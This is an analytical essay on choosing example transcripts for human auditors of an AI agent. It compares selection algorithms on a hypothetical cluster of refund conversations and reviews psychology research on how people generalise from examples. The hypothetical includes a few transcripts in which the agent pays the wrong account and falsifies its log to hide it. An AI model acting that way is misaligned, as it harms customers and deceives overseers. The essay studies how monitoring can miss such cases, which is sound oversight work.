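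Another approach sets a penalty for each example shown instead of fixing how many to show. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a version by Bien and Tibshirani, in which a prototype covers every item within a fixed distance. Their method minimises the number of uncovered items, plus the number of items from other categories covered by mistake, plus the penalty times the number of prototypes. If a similarity of 0.5 counts as close enough, one ordinary refund covers all 1,836 and one dispute covers all 100, but an isolated transcript covers only itself. At any penalty between 1 and 100, the refund cluster gets two prototypes. Below 1 it gets 66, including all four dangerous transcripts, and no penalty gives a number in between.

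Farthest-first selection starts with one transcript, such as the medoid, and then repeatedly adds the one farthest from its nearest chosen example. The goal is to leave no transcript far from every example. The largest distance from any transcript to its nearest example is at most twice what the best possible set of the same size would give.

If the first example is an ordinary refund, all 164 transcripts of other kinds tie for the next place. Once a dispute is chosen, the other disputes are ruled out because their similarity to it is 0.5, while the isolated transcripts remain eligible. If ties are broken at random, the five examples are one ordinary refund, one dispute and three isolated transcripts 98% of the time, and one ordinary refund and four isolated transcripts the other 2%. The overall chance of showing a dangerous transcript is 18.0%.

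Unlike k-medoids, farthest-first selection gives the same result when the ordinary refunds have subtypes, but it favours the strangest transcripts. Four of the five displayed examples come from 8.2% of the cluster, so an auditor who took them as representative would badly misjudge the agent. In real data, the strangest transcripts may just be garbled or in an unexpected language.

Some methods mix central and varied examples. *Reclaiming Low-Quality Instruction Data with Rule-Guided LLM Reconstruction* (2025) describes one that divides a cluster into sub-clusters and takes two members from each, the one nearest the centre and one chosen mainly for diversity. Each sub-cluster must have at least three members, so an isolated transcript cannot form its own sub-cluster.

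### How MMD-critic chooses prototypes

In *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!*, Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) proposed showing prototypes alongside criticisms, which are examples that the prototypes represent badly. They presented criticisms as a way to stop people over-generalising from examples. A small pilot study with human participants gave encouraging results. Their algorithm, MMD-critic, chooses the prototypes first and then the criticisms.

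MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of how much two sets of items differ. To compare the prototypes with the whole cluster, it uses three averages:

- W is the average similarity between two transcripts in the cluster.
- A is the average similarity between a prototype and a transcript in the cluster.
- B is the average similarity between two prototypes.

Each average includes each item's similarity to itself. The squared discrepancy is W − 2A + B. W does not depend on the prototypes, so minimising the discrepancy means maximising 2A − B, which rises as the prototypes become more similar to the cluster and falls as they become more similar to one another. The table gives the result for some possible sets of five prototypes in the isolated version.

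| Five prototypes | 2A | B | 2A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five ordinary refunds | 0.9185 | 0.6000 | 0.3185 |
| Four ordinary refunds and a dispute | 0.7449 | 0.4400 | 0.3049 |
| Four ordinary refunds and an isolated transcript | 0.7350 | 0.4400 | 0.2950 |
| One ordinary refund, one dispute and three isolated transcripts | 0.1944 | 0.2000 | −0.0056 |

A set of five ordinary refunds scores higher than any other combination, despite the penalty for repetition, because the objective favours sets whose make-up resembles the cluster's. One dispute would be 20% of a set of five, but disputes make up only 5% of the cluster. If the algorithm kept adding prototypes one at a time, the first dispute would be the 8th prototype and the first isolated transcript would be the 37th.

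MMD-critic adds transcripts one at a time, taking the best one available at each step, because comparing every possible set would take too long. Under certain conditions, this greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible value. Jitkrittum (2017) gives a sufficient condition in *Examples are not Enough, Learn to Criticize!*, a set of slides on the MMD-critic paper. For n items, the guarantee holds if the similarity between any two different items is at most 1/(n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3) of an item's similarity to itself.

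For 2,000 transcripts the limit is about one eight-billionth. The refund case has similarities of 0.5, so the guarantee does not apply, although the greedy search still finds the best five here. Xplique's *MMDCritic*, a software version of the algorithm, recommends a Gaussian kernel (a similarity that falls off with squared distance) because it can meet the condition. With thousands of items, meeting it would require the similarity to fall off so steeply that almost every pair counted as unrelated, making any transcript about as good a prototype as any other.

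### How MMD-critic chooses criticisms

To find criticisms, the algorithm calculates a witness function for each remaining transcript. This is the transcript's average similarity to the whole cluster minus its average similarity to the prototypes. The result is positive if the prototypes under-represent that kind of transcript and negative if they over-represent it. A criticism's score is the absolute value of this result.

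| Transcript | Average similarity to the cluster | Average similarity to the five prototypes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refund | 0.45925 | 0.5 | 0.04075 |
| Payment dispute | 0.02525 | 0 | 0.02525 |
| Isolated transcript | 0.00050 | 0 | 0.00050 |

Ordinary refunds score highest because they make up all of the prototypes but only 91.8% of the cluster. If the algorithm chose by score alone, all five criticisms would be ordinary refunds, and it would go through the remaining 1,831 ordinary refunds and all 100 disputes before it reached an isolated transcript. Counting only positive values would put the disputes first, but the isolated transcripts would still come after them. The witness function finds groups that the prototypes misrepresent, and an isolated transcript belongs to no group, so its score is just its similarity to itself divided by 2,000.

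In a set of slides, Jitkrittum asks what happens without the log-determinant, the other part of the objective. In the refund cluster, removing it would change which criticisms are chosen. The algorithm puts the similarities between the chosen criticisms in a square table, takes its determinant and adds the natural logarithm of the determinant to the total score. For two criticisms with similarity s, the determinant is 1 − s². Two unrelated transcripts give 1, whose logarithm is 0, so there is no penalty. Two ordinary refunds give 0.75, whose logarithm is −0.288. That penalty is about seven times the score of an ordinary refund.

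The best five criticisms are therefore one ordinary refund, one dispute and three isolated transcripts. Their scores add up to 0.0675, and there is no penalty. As with k-medoids, showing three of the 64 isolated transcripts gives a 17.9% chance of including a dangerous one. The log-determinant compares the criticisms with one another but not with the prototypes, so a sixth ordinary refund takes one of the places.

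The balance between score and diversity is somewhat arbitrary. If the log-determinant had less than about 14% of its standard weight, a second ordinary refund would displace an isolated transcript. The display also has ten examples rather than five, and at that size farthest-first selection would show a dangerous transcript 42% of the time, compared with 2.0% for random drawing.

If the company keeps to five examples, it has to divide them:

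| Prototypes | Criticisms | Chance of showing a dangerous transcript |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 12.2% |
| 2 | 3 | 6.3% |
| 3 | 2 | 0% |

The witness function becomes more useful if the dangerous transcripts resemble one another. Suppose the four have similarity 0.5 among themselves and 0 with everything else. Each then scores 0.00125, compared with 0.0005 for a harmless oddity. After the ordinary refund and the dispute, the third criticism would certainly be a dangerous transcript. Farthest-first selection would gain nothing from the resemblance, since it uses only a transcript's distance from the examples already chosen. But harmless oddities can form small groups too, and any equally similar group of five or more would come before the dangerous four.

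*ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, 2017) extends MMD-critic by giving each prototype a weight. The prototypes with the lowest weights serve as criticisms, so one procedure finds both. In the refund cluster, the five prototypes would again be ordinary refunds with equal weights, so none would work as a criticism.

### When the dangerous transcripts look ordinary

In the look-alike version, MMD-critic is as likely to pick each of the four dangerous transcripts as each of the 1,836 ordinary refunds. It picks six transcripts from this group of 1,840, five as prototypes and one as a criticism, so the chance that at least one is dangerous is 1.3%. The three isolated transcripts on the display all come from the 60 harmless oddities.

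Farthest-first selection does worse than random drawing here. It shows one transcript from the group of 1,840 and fills the rest of the display with disputes and oddities, so its chance of showing one of the four look-alikes is 4 in 1,840, or 0.2%. Five random draws have a 1.0% chance. An auditor who doesn't know which version applies could split the display between the two rules, but the chance of finding a look-alike is tiny with any of these methods. None of the rules are based on how much harm a transcript shows, which would require a separate severity score.

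### What the figures assume

All of these percentages apply when ties are broken at random. Software often takes the first tied item in the file instead, so the order of the transcripts determines what the auditor sees. Shuffling the file first restores these percentages.

The 18% figure assumes that the embedding gives no information about which unusual transcripts are dangerous. Real similarities seldom tie exactly, so farthest-first selection would take the most extreme transcripts. Its chance of showing a dangerous one could then be anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on whether the dangerous transcripts are more unusual than the harmless oddities.

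The similarity assigned to unrelated transcripts matters less. If it were 0.25 instead of 0, MMD-critic would still choose five ordinary refunds as prototypes, and one ordinary refund, one dispute and three isolated transcripts as criticisms.

The figures also cover only whether a dangerous transcript is displayed. The agent falsified the log in all four of these transcripts, so an auditor could read one and notice nothing wrong.

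### Scoring how typical an example is

Before tools such as Clio existed, researchers faced a similar problem with collections of training images too large to inspect. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, scored each image by how well the rest of the collection represented it. They used five measures:

- the smallest change to the image that makes a model classify it differently
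- how much a model's output for the image changes after further training on other data
- how closely several models agree about the image
- how confident those models are
- how strong a privacy guarantee a model can have and still classify the image correctly (such guarantees limit how much a model can learn from any single example)

The five measures correlated strongly with one another across four image collections. They also matched human judgment fairly well. In a study with 400 people, each person saw nine images of one class at a time and picked either the most or the least representative. In a side test, 50 people who saw the same sets of nine agreed 80% of the time on the least representative image but only 27% on the most representative, with 11% expected by chance. Many images may be about equally typical, as the ordinary refunds are in the refund cluster.

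Carlini and colleagues found the disagreements between measures informative. Images with high confidence and agreement but poor scores on the other measures included mislabelled and ambiguous ones, which the models had apparently memorised as exceptions. Images that scored poorly only on the privacy measure formed uncommon but legitimate groups, such as the handwritten 1s with serifs. The payment disputes in the refund cluster are like the serif 1s, a small group with its own pattern.

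Later work showed that such scores are less dependable than they had seemed. Kwok, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias*, compared many scores, including two of Carlini's. Most of the variation in the scores reflected a single notion of difficulty, and the rest was independent from score to score. Rankings also changed considerably when the team retrained the same model. Even with scores averaged over five training runs, an example's rank typically moved by 3% to 10% of the dataset between one set of runs and another. The hardest examples generally varied most. Carlini and colleagues had reported that their results hardly depended on the type of model, but Kwok and colleagues found statistically significant differences between types for many individual examples.

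*Anatomy of a failure* (2026) nevertheless averages several scores into one, on the grounds that each captures a different aspect of difficulty. The average may be more robust than any single score, but it hides the disagreements between scores that Carlini and colleagues used to tell exceptions from uncommon groups.

*Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) tested how well 13 scoring methods found 8 kinds of hard example planted on purpose, including wrong labels, outliers from unrelated data, and rare but valid cases. The methods found randomly mislabelled images and far outliers much more easily than rare but valid cases. The scores also can't be used to identify which kind of hard example has been found. An auditor has the same difficulty identifying what kind of case each of the 64 isolated transcripts is.

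*APEX* (2026) summarises studies in which the examples that classifiers had to memorise were mostly atypical. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) found the reverse in image generators, which memorised common examples first. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) reports that an image generator can memorise a very unusual image from a single copy in its training data, but that the image appeared among 100,000 generated samples only if the training data contained about eight copies. If language models behave similarly, some rare behaviours will be missing from the transcripts, so no rule for choosing examples can show them.

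Auditors cannot apply most of these scores directly to transcripts because the scores require labelled examples and repeated training, while the selection rules require only the similarities.

### The rules compared

The last two columns give the chance that at least one dangerous transcript from the refund cluster appears on the display.

| Rule | Examples shown in the isolated version | What it reveals | Isolated | Look-alike |
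|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five nearest the centre | Five ordinary refunds | The majority | 0% | 1.1% |
| Five random draws | All ordinary refunds 65% of the time | Rough proportions | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| K-medoids, five examples | One ordinary refund, one dispute, three isolated | The main groups, and isolated cases only if the majority has no subtypes | 18% | 0.2% |
| Farthest-first, five examples | Usually one ordinary refund, one dispute, three isolated | The extremes | 18% | 0.2% |
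| MMD-critic, five prototypes | Five ordinary refunds | The majority | 0% | 1.1% |
| The same, plus five criticisms chosen by score alone | Ten ordinary refunds | The majority | 0% | 2.2% |
| The same, plus five criticisms chosen with the log-determinant | Six ordinary refunds, one dispute, three isolated | The majority, one smaller group and a few isolated cases | 18% | 1.3% |

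## What an auditor concludes from a typical example

After reading five transcripts from the refund cluster, an auditor has to form an opinion about the other 1,995. Psychologists call this category-based induction. A person learns that one member of a category has a property and judges how likely it is that other members, or all of them, have it too. Most experiments on it have used animals and invented biological properties, so they can only suggest how an auditor would reason.

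### A disease on an island

In *Inductive judgments about natural categories*, Rips (1975) ran three experiments with 404 undergraduates. The students imagined a small island on which every member of one species, such as rabbits, had a new contagious disease. They then estimated what proportion of another species, such as dogs or bears, would have it. The question has no correct answer, because the students weren't told how the disease spreads.

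To measure how people saw the animals, Rips had one group rate how similar the animals were to one another and to the category name, such as "bird". A scaling program like the one Rosch and Mervis used turned the ratings into distances on a two-dimensional map, and an animal counted as typical if it lay near the category name. A second group made the disease estimates, and Rips tested which distances on the map predicted them.

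In *Category-based induction* (Hampton and Cannon, 2004), two factors were enough to predict how readily students extended a disease from one species to another. They did so more readily when the two species were similar and when the species known to have the disease was typical. How typical the other species was made no detectable difference. *Properties of inductive reasoning* (Heit, 2000), a review of the field, gives an example of each effect. For similarity, people told that rabbits had a property gave higher estimates for dogs than for bears. For typicality, their estimates were higher overall when the property was known in bluejays than when it was known in geese.

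Rips explained the effect of typicality by proposing that when people know little about a property, they assume it is distributed like the properties they know better. A typical bird shares many known properties with other birds, so people expect it to share the unknown one too. The effect seems to depend on closeness to the average. *Reevaluating the determinants of category-based induction* reports that average members support the strongest inferences even in categories whose best example is an ideal (the member that best serves the category's purpose).

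An auditor who makes the same assumption would expect safe behaviour to be distributed in the same way as topic, tone and the order of steps, which are easy to see in a transcript. In the look-alike version of the refund case, this is wrong because the dangerous transcripts match ordinary refunds on all three.

### From robins to ducks, and back

If a typical premise strengthens an inference and a typical conclusion does not, an inference from a typical member to an atypical one should seem stronger than the reverse. Rips found this too, as people thought a disease was more likely to spread from robins to ducks than from ducks to robins.

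Such a difference is hard to justify by similarity. Read the Sequences, a collection of essays on reasoning, points out that the differences between a duck and a robin are the same whichever bird you start from. By Bayes' rule, the chance that ducks have the disease if robins do, divided by the chance that robins have it if ducks do, equals the prior chance that ducks have it divided by the prior chance that robins have it. The inference from robins to ducks should therefore be stronger only if ducks were more likely to have the disease in the first place.

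In the isolated version of the refund case, all 1,836 ordinary refunds are safe, but only 60 of the 64 isolated transcripts are. By Bayes' rule, the inference that other transcripts are safe is therefore stronger from an isolated transcript to an ordinary one than the other way round, though people tend to reason from the ordinary to the isolated. For "dangerous", the stronger inference does run the way people tend to reason, because danger is more common among the isolated transcripts. An auditor would have some reason to be more alarmed by a dangerous ordinary refund than by a dangerous isolated one.

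The evidence for the asymmetry is also fairly weak. Hampton and Cannon describe a later test in which people chose between two arguments, one from bats to mice and one from mice to bats. Mice are the more typical mammals, but the choices split evenly. Ratings of probability showed no significant asymmetry either. The asymmetry appeared reliably only when the pair was mixed with other pairs and people were told that one argument in each pair was always at least slightly better.

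Hampton and Cannon suspected that earlier studies had missed an effect of the conclusion's typicality. When the premise is very typical, a conclusion that resembles it is nearly always typical too, so the effects of similarity and the conclusion's typicality are hard to separate. Hampton and Cannon therefore chose moderately typical premises and paired each with a typical and an atypical conclusion that were equally similar to it. Across 44 such arguments, similarity had by far the largest effect on rated strength (a standardised weight of 0.73), but people were also more willing to extend a property to typical animals (0.25). The premise's typicality had no reliable effect, probably because the premises varied little in typicality.

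If an argument is stronger when either its premise or its conclusion is about a typical case, then arguments from typical to odd cases and from odd to typical cases become more nearly equal in strength. An auditor who has seen the AI handle an ordinary refund safely would also be less sure about an odd transcript than about another ordinary one. But the auditor will have that doubt only if they think of the odd transcript, and a display of five ordinary refunds doesn't remind them that odd ones exist.

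### The similarity-coverage model

Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues (1990), in *Category-based induction*, proposed a model that predicts how convincing people will find such arguments. For their experiments they wanted properties that people had no opinion about, which psychologists call blank. A typical premise was "robins use serotonin as a neurotransmitter". A disease would be less suitable because it may bring to mind what an animal eats or where it lives.

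The model gives the strength of an argument as

strength = α × similarity + (1 − α) × coverage

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the balance between the two parts. Similarity is how much the conclusion resembles whichever premise is most like it. Coverage is the quantity that k-medoids maximises, the average similarity of a category's members to the nearest example. The examples here are the premises, and the category is the smallest one that contains both them and the conclusion.

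Medin, Coley and colleagues, in *A Relevance Theory of Induction*, illustrate coverage with the argument that bears have sesamoid bones, so all mammals do. The model assumes that a person thinks of some mammals, such as dogs, cows and lions, and compares them with bears. If the premise is about whales instead, the same mammals are less similar to whales, so coverage is lower and the argument is weaker. When the conclusion is about the whole category, as it is here, the two parts of the formula are the same and the argument's strength equals the coverage.

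Adding premises usually strengthens an argument, and diverse premises usually strengthen it more than similar ones. Suppose crows have some property, and the conclusion is that birds in general have it. Learning that blackbirds have it too adds little support, because most birds that resemble a blackbird also resemble a crow. Learning that ducks have it adds more, because geese, swans and gulls resemble ducks much more than they resemble crows.

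People also seek out diverse evidence. In a 1995 experiment by Alejandro López that Heit describes, participants learned that lions had a property and could test one more species before deciding whether all mammals had it. They consistently preferred a dissimilar animal, such as a goat, to a leopard. An auditor with the same habit who had seen an ordinary refund and could ask for one more transcript would choose a different kind of case.

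Adding a more diverse example can also weaken an argument, though. Osherson and colleagues found that people judged the argument from flies to bees stronger than the argument from flies and orangutans to bees. According to the model, flies and bees share the category of insects, which flies cover well. Adding orangutans widens the category to all animals, which flies and orangutans together cover poorly.

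### What the model predicts for the refund cluster

The similarities in the refund case are enough to calculate coverage for any set of examples. The table uses the isolated version and assumes that the auditor treats the whole cluster of 2,000 as the category.

| Transcripts known to have the property | Coverage |
|---|---|
| One ordinary refund | 0.4593 |
| Two ordinary refunds | 0.4595 |
| Five ordinary refunds | 0.4603 |
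| One ordinary refund and one payment dispute | 0.4845 |
| One payment dispute | 0.0253 |
| One dangerous transcript | 0.0005 |
| All four dangerous transcripts | 0.0020 |

These numbers are useful for comparing arguments. They are not probabilities, and 0.46 does not mean that an auditor would be 46% sure.

Auditors easily extend the judgement "safe" from a typical transcript to the whole cluster. An auditor who accepts this inference has nearly as much reason to do so after reading one ordinary refund transcript as after reading five. Following the first refund with a dispute supports the inference more than following it with four more refunds, but only slightly, because disputes make up only 5% of the cluster.

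On this model, one isolated dangerous transcript gives very little support for concluding that the whole cluster is dangerous. The argument is about one nine-hundredth as strong as the argument from one ordinary refund. Even seeing all four such transcripts would give an auditor a much weaker argument than seeing a single dispute. The model therefore predicts that the auditor would treat the wrong payment as a one-off.

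That would make displays less effective even when they include a dangerous transcript. Suppose k-medoids selects an ordinary refund, a dispute, two odd but harmless transcripts and one dangerous transcript. The four safe examples have a coverage of 0.4855 and the dangerous one has 0.0005, a ratio of 971 to 1. The model has no rule for combining examples that support opposite conclusions, but an auditor who weighed them in these proportions would conclude that the cluster was safe.

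The model also reproduces a mistake that Osherson and colleagues found in people. Their participants judged "robins secrete uric acid crystals, so all birds do" to be stronger than "robins secrete uric acid crystals, so ostriches do". Ostriches are birds, so the first conclusion cannot be more probable than the second. In the refund cluster, the argument from an ordinary refund to the whole cluster has strength 0.459. An isolated transcript has no similarity to that refund, so the argument from the refund to the transcript has strength 0.459 × (1 − α), or 0.230 if α is 0.5. An auditor could therefore be more willing to approve the whole cluster than one isolated transcript in it.

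In the look-alike version, a dangerous transcript has a coverage of 0.46, the same as an ordinary refund. If the auditor read one and noticed the wrong account number, the model predicts that the auditor would think the danger extended to the whole cluster. The auditor's alarm would depend on whether the rest of the conversation looked normal, even though the harm and its frequency, 4 in 2,000, are the same in both versions.

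Both predictions, that auditors will generalise "safe" but not "dangerous", come from experiments about animals and invented properties. Neither Osherson and colleagues nor Rips tested auditors or transcripts. The nearest evidence on AI outputs comes from *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024), which collected 19,000 examples of how people generalise from what a language model gets right or wrong to where else it might succeed. Models such as GPT-4 could do worse on the tasks people chose them for, because they did not succeed where people expected. The result suggests that people generalise from a model's good performance to cases where it fails, though the study was about beliefs in a model's ability, not its safety.

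### People who reason from causes

The effects of typicality and diversity are very reliable among American undergraduates. They are much less so among people who know the category well. Medin and colleagues summarise three comparisons:

| Group | Subject | Effect of typicality | Effect of diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US undergraduates | Mammals, birds | Yes | Yes |
| Itza' Maya of Guatemala | Mammals | Yes | None, or reversed |
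| Itza' Maya of Guatemala | Birds | Not reliable | Not reliable |
| US bird experts | Birds | Not reliable | Not reliable |
| Tree taxonomists | Trees | No | Yes |
| Park maintenance workers | Trees | No | Reversed |

Culture alone does not explain this pattern. The American bird experts answered like the Itza', and Heit reports that Korean university students show the diversity effect. The Itza' also showed this effect when their knowledge of plants and animals did not help. When asked how they would check two bags of corn, they tended to prefer inspecting one cob from each bag over two from the same bag.

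The experts often reasoned from causes. One tree expert thought a disease of river birches was more likely than a disease of white oaks to affect all trees, because birches are very susceptible and "if one gets it they all get it". Next he chose the disease of the ginkgo, reasoning that ginkgos are so resistant that anything able to infect one must be powerful. He felt he had contradicted himself, but the answers are consistent, because in each case he used what he knew about the tree to estimate how far the disease would spread.

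An auditor who knows how the agent works could reason about the wrong payment in the same way. If the agent had picked the wrong one of two accounts with similar names, every refund involving similar names would be suspect, however ordinary it looked. The ginkgo argument also applies, because if an agent that is normally careful with its log has falsified it, whatever made it do so may be strong enough to affect other conversations. But an auditor might also use causal reasoning to excuse the agent, blaming the strange wording of the conversation and concluding that ordinary customers would never trigger the fault.

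Medin and colleagues explain both kinds of reasoning with a relevance theory of induction. People assume that a premise is informative, so they ask why they have been told about this animal and not another. If they are told that skunks have some property, they think of stripes when asked whether zebras have it too, and of smell when asked about onions. If they are told that penguins have some property, they expect it to be unusual, perhaps connected with swimming or the cold, because penguins are unusual birds.

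They tested the theory on 204 students in the United States, Australia and Belgium, who rated arguments on a nine-point scale. The students judged arguments stronger when they followed a causal path, such as from gazelles to lions, than when they were reversed (4.69 against 4.12). An extra premise could weaken an argument by drawing attention to a feature that the conclusion lacked. For example, a property of brown bears seemed less likely to hold for buffalo if polar bears and grizzlies had it too, because it then looked like a property of bears. Arguments with one premise averaged 5.17, and those with added premises of this kind averaged 4.63.

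Some of the predictions failed. A causal link did not reliably outweigh similarity, and causally linked premises strengthened an argument that the theory predicted they would weaken. The significant differences were mostly only about half a point. Still, the experiment shows that undergraduates use causal knowledge when they have it, so an auditor need not be a specialist to do the same.

Relevance theory and the similarity-coverage model make much the same prediction about an odd dangerous transcript, but for different reasons. According to relevance theory, an auditor may connect the danger with whatever makes the transcript unusual, like the penguin, and so not expect it in other transcripts.

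According to the similarity-coverage model, five ordinary refunds support the conclusion that the whole cluster is safe very slightly better than one does. Relevance theory allows the opposite. From five near-identical refunds, as with the three kinds of bear, an attentive auditor may infer that what they have learned applies only to straightforward refunds. They would then be less confident about the disputes than if they had seen a single example.

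### Whether typicality has an effect of its own

Typical animals tend to resemble most other animals in their category, so the effect of typicality might really be an effect of similarity. Two experiments at Cardiff University used drawings of rocket ships in two invented categories to try to separate the two effects. The rockets varied in four visible features, such as the width of the wings. Cutaway drawings of a typical rocket and an atypical one showed different internal parts. The 48 students in each experiment had to say which part another rocket contained.

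When the new rocket shared three of its four features with the typical rocket and three with the atypical one, the students showed no preference for the typical rocket's part. When it resembled the typical rocket more, they chose that rocket's part. The same students then rated arguments about real animals and, as usual, rated those with a typical premise higher than those with an atypical one, by 4.63 to 3.46 in the first experiment and 4.73 to 4.06 in the second. The effect with animals may therefore come from small differences in similarity that earlier studies did not remove, or it may depend on knowledge that people have about birds and mammals but not about imaginary rockets.

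If only similarity matters, α is 1, and the predicted strength of the argument from an ordinary refund to an isolated transcript falls to zero. The argument to the whole cluster keeps its strength of 0.459, because an ordinary refund is similar to most of the cluster. An auditor asked about the whole cluster would therefore still conclude too much from the typical example.

One result fits this prediction less well. In some trials the students knew only a new rocket's category and saw none of its features, much as an auditor knows only the label of a transcript that is not on the display. They showed no reliable preference for the typical rocket's part, although the typical rocket resembled the category as a whole more closely. But the contrast was small. On average the typical rocket shared 2.8 of its four features with each other member, and the atypical one shared 2.0. The contrast between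 an ordinary refund and an isolated transcript is much larger, at more than 900 to 1.

### What kind of property safe behaviour is

How far people extend a property depends on what the property is. People think their own house is more likely to be burgled after a burglary next door, but not more likely to be painted blue after the neighbours paint theirs blue. Heit uses this example to introduce a large body of evidence that adults and children distinguish properties that seem permanent and general from those that seem temporary or peculiar to one case. Even two-year-olds extended a new property from one bird to another when both were called "bird", but did not reliably do so when the only thing the animals had in common was being wet.

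People also consider how much a category varies. In 1983, Richard Nisbett and colleagues told participants about discoveries on a remote island, including a substance called floridium and a people called the Barratos. Participants concluded from one sample that nearly all floridium would conduct electricity, but they were unwilling to conclude much about the other Barratos after hearing that one was obese. Larger samples made them more confident about the Barratos.

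The refund transcripts are more like the Barratos than like samples of floridium, because a language model's behaviour varies with the wording of a request, the customer's records and the responses of other software. It can also vary between two attempts at the same request. But an auditor could still find one safe refund as convincing as one sample of floridium, because every conversation in the cluster involves the same agent and people are used to software that does the same thing each time. A label such as "refund requests" doesn't describe the variation and may make the cluster seem uniform.

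"Safe" also differs from the blank properties in the experiments because it describes the absence of harm. A robin that uses serotonin has a feature that other birds may share through common ancestry. A safe refund transcript shows only that nothing harmful happened in that conversation. The agent might have checked the account number carefully, or it might have had only one account to choose from. Only careful checking would be a reason to expect the next conversation to be safe, and the auditor may be unable to tell from the transcript which explanation is right.

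"Dangerous" is different because one case can establish something about the agent. A transcript in which the agent falsifies its log proves that this agent, with these instructions, can falsify a log. An auditor who wants to estimate how often that happens needs other evidence. The similarity-coverage model does not account for this difference between the two properties. It gives the dangerous transcript almost no weight because it measures support for the claim that the whole cluster shares the property, when the auditor needs to know whether any of it does.

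People may not make the same mistake when a property is alarming. Most English speakers accept the sentence "ticks carry Lyme disease", although most ticks do not. An auditor might be just as ready to say "this agent falsifies logs" after reading one transcript, and would then give the case far more weight than its coverage suggests. That warning would not show how often the agent does this, but it would be enough to start a search for more cases. The auditor would have to be judging the agent as well as the cluster, though. An auditor asked only whether "refund requests" are generally handled well can correctly answer yes, even after reading a transcript in which the agent sent a customer's money to a stranger and hid the transfer.

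## What varied examples add, and how people judge what is left out

Auditors use examples to form an opinion of the cluster, but they also use the ones they remember to judge the next transcript they read, and they have to guess what the display left out. Psychologists have studied these last two tasks, though mostly with line lengths, dot patterns and explanations for why a car won't start.

### What one remembered case can do

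In a prototype model, people learn a category by storing something like the average of its members, then compare each new item with that average. Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed in 1978 that people instead remember individual cases. Robert Nosofsky extended their idea in 1986 as the generalized context model. Patil, Kopeć and colleagues describe and use this model in *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*. In this model, remembered cases come to mind in proportion to their similarity to the new item, and people tend to choose the category with the greatest total similarity.

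For an auditor who sorts transcripts into acceptable and unacceptable, the formula is

P(unacceptable) = (b + U)^γ / [(b + U)^γ + (b + A)^γ]

U is the new transcript's total similarity to the unacceptable transcripts the auditor remembers, and A is its total similarity to the acceptable ones. The similarity between two transcripts is e^(−c × distance), where c sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. b stands for irrelevant memories, and γ measures how decisively the auditor follows the evidence. A low γ describes someone who decides after recalling only a few cases.

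Suppose an auditor judges refunds only by the number of steps the agent took. The auditor remembers five acceptable refunds that took 10 steps each and four unacceptable ones that took 14 each, in which the agent kept repeating itself. The auditor also remembers one unacceptable refund that took 6 steps, in which the agent skipped a check on the account. The next transcript has 7 steps.

With c = 1, b = 0 and γ = 1, the new transcript has similarity e^−3, or 0.050, to each acceptable refund, so A is 0.249. Its similarity to the 6-step refund is e^−1, or 0.368. The four long refunds together add only 0.004, so U is 0.372. The chance that the auditor calls the new transcript unacceptable is 0.372/(0.372 + 0.249), or 60%. A prototype model averages the unacceptable refunds first, which gives 12.4 steps, or 14 without the 6-step refund, and both averages are far from the new transcript's 7 steps.

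| Model | Chance of "unacceptable" without the 6-step refund | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | 1.8% | 8.3% |
| Exemplar | 1.4% | 60% |

Under the exemplar model, adding more typical examples reduces the influence of the odd one. If the auditor remembered 20 acceptable 10-step refunds instead of 5, the 60% would fall to 27%.

Exemplar models have predicted how people learn categories well, but people also use other strategies. They may follow a rule, such as rejecting every refund in which the agent skipped the check. They may also compare each item only with the one before it. *How experimental trial context affects perceptual categorization* illustrates this with ten objects arranged by size, the first five in category A and the rest in B. Someone who has just learned that object 10 belongs to B can correctly put object 3 in A because the two are very different. An auditor who did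 this might pass a slightly faulty refund because it came right after a much worse one.

A remembered example is less useful in the refund case. Suppose the display shows four ordinary refunds and one dangerous transcript, the auditor notices the false log entry, and the auditor judges similarity as the embedding does. In the isolated version, the other three dangerous transcripts have no similarity to the one on the display, so remembering it does not help the auditor recognise them. In the look-alike version, every ordinary refund has similarity 0.5 to all five examples. The model predicts that the auditor will reject 20% of the ordinary refunds and 20% of the remaining dangerous ones, which is no better than guessing.

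Nosofsky's full model avoids this problem because in it people can give some features more weight than others. An auditor who learned from the one dangerous transcript to compare account numbers could separate the look-alikes from the ordinary refunds almost perfectly. An odd example may therefore be useful mainly for the feature it draws attention to, and highlighting the two account numbers in the display would make that feature much harder to miss.

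### Varied examples widen a category

In 1968 Michael Posner and Steven Keele taught people to sort patterns of dots into categories. Each category had a prototype that the learners did not see during training. Instead, they saw distortions of it, made by moving the dots at random. Some people learned from slight distortions and others from larger ones. Those who saw the larger distortions found the categories harder to learn but were better at sorting new patterns that were even more distorted.

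In 1984, Lisbeth Fried and Keith Holyoak reported a related effect in people who had learned one tightly grouped category and one loose one. These people tended to put ambiguous new patterns in the loose category. They had apparently learned how much each category's members vary, as well as what they look like.

Varied examples widen the category they belong to, which is usually a reason to show them. But when farthest-first selection displays three isolated transcripts from the refund cluster, all three are harmless 82% of the time, and an auditor who reads them learns that acceptable transcripts can be very strange. Of the 64 isolated transcripts, 60 are strange but acceptable, and seeing them could make the auditor more likely to accept the four that are not acceptable. Varied examples of unacceptable behaviour would widen the auditor's idea of what is unacceptable, but they are harder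 to find.

### When cleaner examples work better

Several experiments by Bradley Love and his colleagues suggest that more variation does not always help. *Determinants of learning difficulty and boundary uncertainty in unidimensional category learning* (Giguère and Love, 2011) reports three studies, two with perceptual categories and one with baseball games. In each study, some people learned from idealised examples, which had less variation or more consistent feedback than the real ones. They did better on realistic test items than people who had trained on realistic examples.

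In the baseball training described in Medical Xpress' *'Clean' your memory to pick a winner, study says* (2013), participants predicted the winners of Major League games and learned after each one whether they were right. One group received the true results, while the other received results that the researchers had changed so that the higher-ranked team always won. TheVgroup given the changed results was significantly better at predicting the remaining games, and came close to a computer model designed to predict as well as possible.

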